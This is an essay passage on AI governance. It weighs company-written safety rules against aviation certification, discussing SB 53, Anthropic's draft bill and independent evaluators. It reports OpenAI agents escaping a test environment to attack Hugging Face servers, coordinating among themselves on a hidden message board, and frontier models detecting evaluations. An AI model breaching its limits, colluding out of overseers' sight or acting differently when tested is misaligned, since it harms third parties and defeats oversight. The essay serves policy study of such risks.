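California then made the practice compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that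 a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, arguing that it would require every large developer to do what responsible ones already did. That is a fair argument for such a law, because a company can drop a voluntary policy when a competitor pulls ahead. In California, dropping its framework would now break the law.

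Legislators copied the companies' practice of having a policy, but not the content of any company's policy. Each company decides which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them. SB 53 therefore resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no Californian official has to approve a company's framework. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

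This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives a novice significant help in making a pathogen, and another promises to "take appropriate measures". If both released such a model without delay, the attorney general could prove that the first had broken its promise but would struggle to prove that the second had. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. Publishing the promises may put more pressure on companies than the fine does, since journalists, customers and rival companies can see who has promised less.

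### Testing agreements and the lack of a federal law

The federal government has relied on agreements with AI companies. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI and company staff work on tests together, so the arrangement most resembles joint research.

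OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testing had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which an attacker could combine to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Companies have good reason to fix such flaws anyway, so the episode does not show what a company would do if CAISI, which cannot stop a release, advised against releasing a profitable model.

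Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by early December 2026. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the companies' September warnings had met political intransigence in Washington. On 29 September the companies signed the White House accord instead. It provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, as *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported. Doing so without rewriting the text would turn the companies' own promises into regulation.

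Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to act. President Trump could veto a bill, and an academic quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) said a bipartisan majority large enough to override him was possible but unlikely.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately. That draft is the clearest available evidence of what a frontier company asks for when it writes the rule itself.

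Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same figures but requires the risk to be "material" rather than imminent. If evaluators thought a model had a 10% chance of enabling an attack that killed 1,000 people within three years, a court might well decide that the danger was not imminent, even though the expected toll would be 100 deaths.

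Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker:

- Both require outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft these could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".
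- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public. The draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.
- The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe enough.
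- Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejected it, arguing that a circulated draft becomes the starting point for negotiation and so reveals what the company would accept. Cimino also conceded that the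 wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing. A company that has clashed with the administration can reasonably ask for protection against arbitrary decisions, and a court hearing provides it. But that concern does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves. It also does not explain why the regulator should be unable to update its standards, given that Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

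### The charge of regulatory capture

Six weeks after the leak, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive asked for something considerably stricter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down, and outlines legislation with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or put one to use internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
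2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that the government licenses, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or training and use inside the company, through a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier company would admit evaluators with access similar to that of employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
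5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

His main argument for making restraint compulsory is that voluntary restraint fails if a single company abandons it. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote, in a passage Stanton quotes. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

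David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models, and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report the exchange in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* and add that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download some of them and strip out the safeguards.

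Sacks is right that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, and a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. Whether the start-up has to pay depends on the definition of a frontier model, which Amodei's outline leaves to Congress. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt it. The objection therefore supports drafting the definition carefully much more strongly than it supports having no law.

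The speed limit could favour Anthropic in a way that Sacks does not address. If every leading company must wait before using its best model for research, the one ahead when the rule begins is more likely to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out after Amodei's first essay in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic has also accepted some delays that no law required. It postponed training its next model by about six weeks and now waits 14 days before a new model may work on improving future ones. That wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei suggests for everyone.

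Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules strict enough to exclude competitors, as in Stigler's account of capture, while Hashim accuses it of wanting rules too weak to restrain it. The documents support Hashim's charge better, because the October draft contains clauses that would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Capture remains unproven, since Congress has enacted nothing. The November outline would reverse the draft's approach to licensing and probably to blocking models. The version Anthropic's lobbyists promote in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than either text is now.

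### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to slow AI development together face a legal problem, because competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

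Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

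The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that they may all ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which collective restraint replaces each company's responsibility for its own conduct. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety.

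In his essay, Amodei had already asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

To win, the plaintiffs must show there was an agreement, and public statements of support on a single day are weak evidence of one. Calls for legislation carry even less legal risk, because American courts have long protected competitors who jointly petition the government. The suit may still change how companies behave. In November Amodei described Anthropic's delays as "voluntary and unilateral", the kind of slowdown the plaintiffs say they accept.

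The suit strengthens the case for involving a regulator in rule-writing. If four companies privately agree on how long to wait between models, they look like a cartel, even if safety is their only motive. Their legal position is much stronger if they advise an agency that makes the decision and publishes it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's third element already exists in voluntary form. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has six staff at Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI has agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) set out the terms.

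| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the stronger of the two because an evaluator who can move around a company like an employee may find problems that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

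Some redaction is unavoidable, because a report that explained how to steal a model or bypass its safeguards would do harm. But a company could also remove the detail that makes a criticism convincing. Evaluators could reduce this risk by marking each cut and stating whether it affects their conclusions. Delay can matter as much as redaction, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the model has been on sale for two months.

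Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish what it finds, but it cannot order Anthropic to act, and no federal law requires Anthropic to keep METR there. Amodei's November outline would make access compulsory and give the government power to act on the results, which would resolve much of this objection.

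Until then, SB 53 offers a partial substitute. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken its own published framework, California's attorney general would have evidence that the state could hardly have gathered on its own. METR also works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices, much as EASA and the FAA could each learn from Collins. But because of this overlap, a danger that METR's methods fail to detect could go unnoticed at both.

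## Whether the aviation comparison holds for frontier AI

Aviation firms have helped write their own safety rules for decades, and flying is very safe. A passenger on a US airline now has less than a 1 in 98 million chance of dying, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Researchers who design AI oversight often look to this record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of such work, found that they treat the FAA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as "potential blueprints".

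The record is a reason to let AI companies help write their rules only if frontier AI shares the conditions that keep joint drafting reasonably safe in aviation. At least six matter:

| Condition | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product has a defined function and operating conditions | Yes | No for a model, sometimes for a product built on it |
| Regulators can grade the severity of harm | Yes | Partly |
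| The regulator can refuse approval | Yes | Partly, and without a settled procedure in the US |
| Firms lose by a rival's accident | Mostly | Partly |
| Independent investigators examine failures, and changes follow | Mostly | Rarely |
| Other countries' regulators check the result | Often | Rarely |

### Hunt's race to the top

Will Hunt made an early version of the comparison in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020). Hunt asked whether competition would push aviation firms to adopt AI before it was safe, and found little sign of this in interviews and a study of how the industry used automation. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, calls the finding a "gentle race to the top". Firms were starting with maintenance, route planning and advice to staff, and were waiting for standards before giving AI control of an aircraft.

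In an article for Fortune (2020), Hunt gave the example of Andy Taylor, a Heathrow air traffic controller who was developing an AI system to report when an aircraft had cleared the runway. Taylor's biggest obstacle was the lack of safety rules for AI, because he had no requirement he could meet to show that the system was acceptable. Aircraft manufacturers were also reluctant to invest in products that future rules might exclude.

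The aviation comparison depends on a requirement for approval before use, which frontier AI mostly lacks. Nobody may put a new system on an airliner until the authority approves it, so manufacturers lose sales while a standard is missing and want it finished. An AI company can usually release a model without any standard, and slow drafting may save it the cost of complying. AI companies therefore have less reason to help finish a demanding rule, even if they know as much about their products as Boeing does about aircraft.

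### Functions and grades of harm

Aviation authorities approve a product for a stated use in stated conditions, but a frontier model has no single stated use. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that developers cannot anticipate and test every use of a general system, and that people who use it in a new way may know too little about its design to see what could go wrong.

Some of aviation's practices can still apply to frontier AI. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's requirements cannot transfer to AI systems but can transfer to the documents that specify how those systems should behave. For instance, a company could link every promise in its safety policy to a test and a record of the result. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also doubts that aviation's technical standards fit AI, but recommends its principles of documentation, responsibility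 and independent validation. These practices would make it easier to catch a company breaking its promises, but they would not make the model behave as the document specifies.

A product built on a model can have a defined function. If a firm sells an agent that only matches invoices to orders, a regulator can list its inputs, set an error limit and test it. Drafting rules jointly, as in aviation, therefore suits such products much better than it suits the general models they are built on.

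*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that aviation proves numerical safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems, and adds that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. This overstates the reach of aviation's numerical limits, which apply to an aircraft's systems and not to the software inside them. The crash record also holds only because the 737 MAX crashes don't count as software failures, since MCAS, the flight-control software involved, did what its designers had specified.

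Aviation has an agreed scale of outcomes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, argues that AI has "no common measuring stick", whereas each hazard category of nuclear facility has its own required safeguards. It recommends that US agencies publish a similar scale for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Legislators can easily rank outcomes by deaths and financial losses, but assigning a model to a rank is harder because the same model may write a birthday card in one conversation and help plan a cyberattack in the next. A regulator could grade each model by the most harmful thing it can do, much as laboratories set precautions for a pathogen according to how dangerous it is. This is workable, but it would impose the heaviest controls on many harmless uses.

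### The power to refuse

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a frontier model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both down for everyone, and restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the lack of any standard review. According to Anthropic, the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model that stays on American servers, and one of Anthropic's customers sued.

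The FAA refuses a certificate when a design fails a published requirement, so a manufacturer gains from helping to make the requirement clear and workable. A company that cannot predict why the government might stop its AI model gains more from lobbying officials than from helping to write rules.

Two proposals from July 2026 would change this. A House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a federal regulator. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The mandatory stage would be much closer to aviation. The Council on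 Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that the plan leaves open whether the body would have guaranteed access to models. Companies currently decide for each release whether to give evaluators access.

### A rival's accident

A crash hurts business across the aviation industry, because frightened passengers may stay home no matter which firm built the aircraft. Gupta recounts that airlines' protests led Airbus to retract an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's. This shared interest has limits, since airlines that lose confidence in one manufacturer can order from another.

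The victims of an AI failure may never have used the model. If an agent damages a hospital's computers, the developer's customers have little reason to cancel their subscriptions, and its rivals' customers have even less. But AI companies do share the political consequences. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, members of Congress proposed powers over risky models in general. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, incident reporting and checks before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

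AI companies can also profit from a rival's flaw. Rasser writes that the June order followed a report by Amazon's security researchers, who had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Amazon's chief executive passed their findings to the Treasury secretary. Rivals are well placed to find dangerous flaws, and reporting them serves the public. But companies that expect rivals to use a disclosure against them will be slower to admit failures in a standards committee.

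### Capping use and freezing models

Two limits from aviation may be harder to apply to frontier AI than they look. One is the ceiling at DAL C, which keeps learned models out of the most critical functions. The other is the restriction to models that finish learning before they enter service. Both would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose agent that can run code, browse the web and use any account its customer connects, and whose developer updates it every two weeks.

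To cap an AI agent's use, a regulator has to know the worst harm a failure could cause. An error is minor if the agent is tidying a spreadsheet, but it can kill if a hospital has connected the agent to a prescribing system, which the developer may not know about. The cap therefore has to apply to the agent's permissions. For example, a developer could block it from changing prescriptions, or from spending more than $500 without a person's approval.

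Such a cap works only if the barriers around the agent hold. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that carried out the July break-in, and had given them only a test to complete. Judged by that task, a failure would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. But the agents ran code on 41 production servers at the other company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A regulator should therefore set the grade by what the agent could do if it escaped its limits, and demand equally strong evidence that the limits hold. Limiting permissions also does not stop a model from giving out harmful knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. To prevent that, a cap would have to restrict what the model tells people or who may use it.

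The first question about freezing the agent is how much work it would create for reviewers. Giving each of its 26 updates a year a 30-day review would take 780 days of work, enough to keep more than two teams permanently busy. A government could afford that for a few companies, and it could save money by reviewing only large changes in full. But somebody would have to judge which changes were large, and Boeing did not list MCAS among the significant changes to the 737.

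An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights do not, because it may keep notes from earlier tasks, gain new tools or take instructions from other agents. In the July incident, agents shared methods on an improvised message board and assigned one another work. Approval would therefore have to cover the agent's memory, tools and communication channels as well as the model, and a change to any of them could require new tests.

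Even for a fully frozen agent, testing would prove less than it does for an aircraft component. By the rule of 3/n, 3 million tasks without a serious failure would show with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one task in a million. At 10 million tasks a day, that still allows up to ten serious failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in service as it did in the test. A network that recommends cruising altitudes cannot recognise a test and adjust its outputs, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that frontier models can, recognising evaluations with up to 80% accuracy.

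Capping what an agent may access is more useful than freezing the model, because a regulator can set the cap without understanding how the agent works. Freezing is still worth requiring because it lets evaluators repeat a test on the same model, but it is not enough to justify dangerous uses.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose a different way to use private expertise. They think that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, and that leaving the details to industry puts public choices in private hands. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate. Under their plan:

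1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence.
3. Each AI company has to hire a licensed regulator, which sets requirements, checks compliance and can impose penalties.
4. The government audits the results and can suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence.

Under this scheme, the government still decides how much risk is acceptable, but the companies that must follow the technical method no longer choose it. The scheme should work best where failures are frequent enough to measure, as with car accidents. Hadfield and Clark also apply it to the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. An expert group would license testing firms that could give "high confidence" that a model was safe from such misuse. The scheme would depend on the experts' judgement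 of the tests, because a government cannot wait for attacks to show which testing firms are reliable.

The private regulators would also depend on the companies for their income. If six frontier companies were split equally among three regulators, each regulator would lose half its revenue when one of its two clients left. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail where there are only two or three developers, and that regulators might help clients cheat. They cite the 737 MAX as a warning against underfunding government oversight of those who do the checking. Under their scheme, a government needs fewer experts, but it still needs enough to recognise a lenient regulator.

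### Who investigates a failure

Aviation's investigations are thorough and costly. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million searching the seabed for the wreck, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. They found that ice had disabled the speed sensors before the autopilot disconnected. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of the FAA and can only recommend changes, but the FAA can make them compulsory. The system can still be too slow, as it was between the two 737 MAX crashes.

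The inquiry into the agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was much less independent. OpenAI investigated the incident itself with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike (OpenAI, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). It also agreed to a separate inquiry by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

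| | NTSB accident investigation | METR's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | An agreement with OpenAI |
| Scope | The board decides | Seven agreed questions, with dates that OpenAI chose |
| Access | Legal power to demand evidence | Data that OpenAI supplied |
| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could redact anything not already public |
| Effect | Recommendations that the FAA can make compulsory | Findings that bound nobody |

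METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. Because they had so little time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read the records.

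The report was not flattering to OpenAI, even under these conditions. The investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted that some of their drafting choices were affected by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. An accident investigator with the legal power to demand evidence has less reason to worry about being invited back.

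The most serious limit was that the agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Accident investigators study such matters so that regulators know what to change. METR itself had been calling for inquiries into root causes, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, as posted on the LessWrong forum, wanted a neutral party to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" and thought legislation might have to require it.

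OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had no authority to judge whether this was enough, or to make other companies do the same. European law only partly fills this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it requires providers to investigate incidents, but has no specific rule requiring providers of AI systems to report what they find.

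*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes something closer to aviation. Before releasing a model, a company would write a case for why the model does not threaten national security. It would then have 24 hours to tell the government about any event that weakened a claim in that case. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents using an improvised message board. If the company had claimed in such a case that its agents were isolated, it would have had to report the problem more than a week before the main attack began on 8 July. However, the proposed rule covers models released to the public, and the main model in the attack was an internal prototype, so the rule would need to cover internal use too.

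*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to separate AI incident reporting from legal liability, as aviation does to encourage frank reports. This makes sense for an engineer who admits a mistake, but it should not protect a company whose employees conceal a danger, as Boeing's did.

### Checks by other countries

EASA's separate review of the 737 MAX mattered because EASA could keep the aircraft out of the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release but has no comparable power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that companies can refuse it access, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when they do. The European Commission is the more plausible second regulator because it can fine providers.

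An American body might also struggle to win trust abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allied governments to hesitate to accept the judgement of an organisation that American AI companies fund. Rasser recommends working towards mutual recognition, in which allies accept one another's reviews. Hadfield and Clark would let several countries license the same private regulator, so a company could satisfy them all with one set of tests.

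Mutual recognition saves money, but it removes the independent review that made EASA useful after the 737 MAX crashes. For the most dangerous capabilities, allies would do better to share test results and methods but make their own certification decisions.

### What the 737 MAX suggests about company-run evaluations

Staff who test their own company's AI model are in a similar position to Boeing's authorised representatives, except that they do not formally act for a regulator. Boeing's representatives raised the right doubts about MCAS, but only with colleagues. At OpenAI, on-call staff considered the alert of 27 June and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The Next Web reported that the company later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a quicker response. There is no sign that OpenAI's staff hid anything, and a single alert is easier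 to interpret afterwards. In both cases, though, people inside the company judged a warning that an outsider might have taken more seriously.

The FAA meant to delegate only what it understood well. By that standard, a government should delegate very little of the testing of frontier models, because so much of their behaviour is new. But few governments have enough specialists to test every model themselves, so companies will continue to do much of the work. The 737 MAX case suggests that companies should at least have to refer unresolved doubts to an outside body, which could repeat the most important tests, and that employees who raise those doubts should be protected.

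### What it suggests about company-written rules

The Boeing 737 MAX case offers less evidence about rules that companies help to write. The weak point was the guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. It deserved distrust because it lacked good evidence, regardless of who wrote it. Regulators should also judge an AI company's threshold for dangerous capability by the evidence behind it. Before a regulator adopts the threshold, the company should have to show what harm a model just below it could do.

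The advice manufacturers gave the FAA on how far to rely on them is a better warning. AI companies have useful knowledge about how to test a model, but they also have a strong stake in who checks the tests and what happens when a model fails. Anthropic's draft bill dealt with those questions and would have let evaluators certify themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies could fund shared testing tools. With separate funding, company engineers could still take part in the discussion, but the people writing the definitions could more easily reject their advice.
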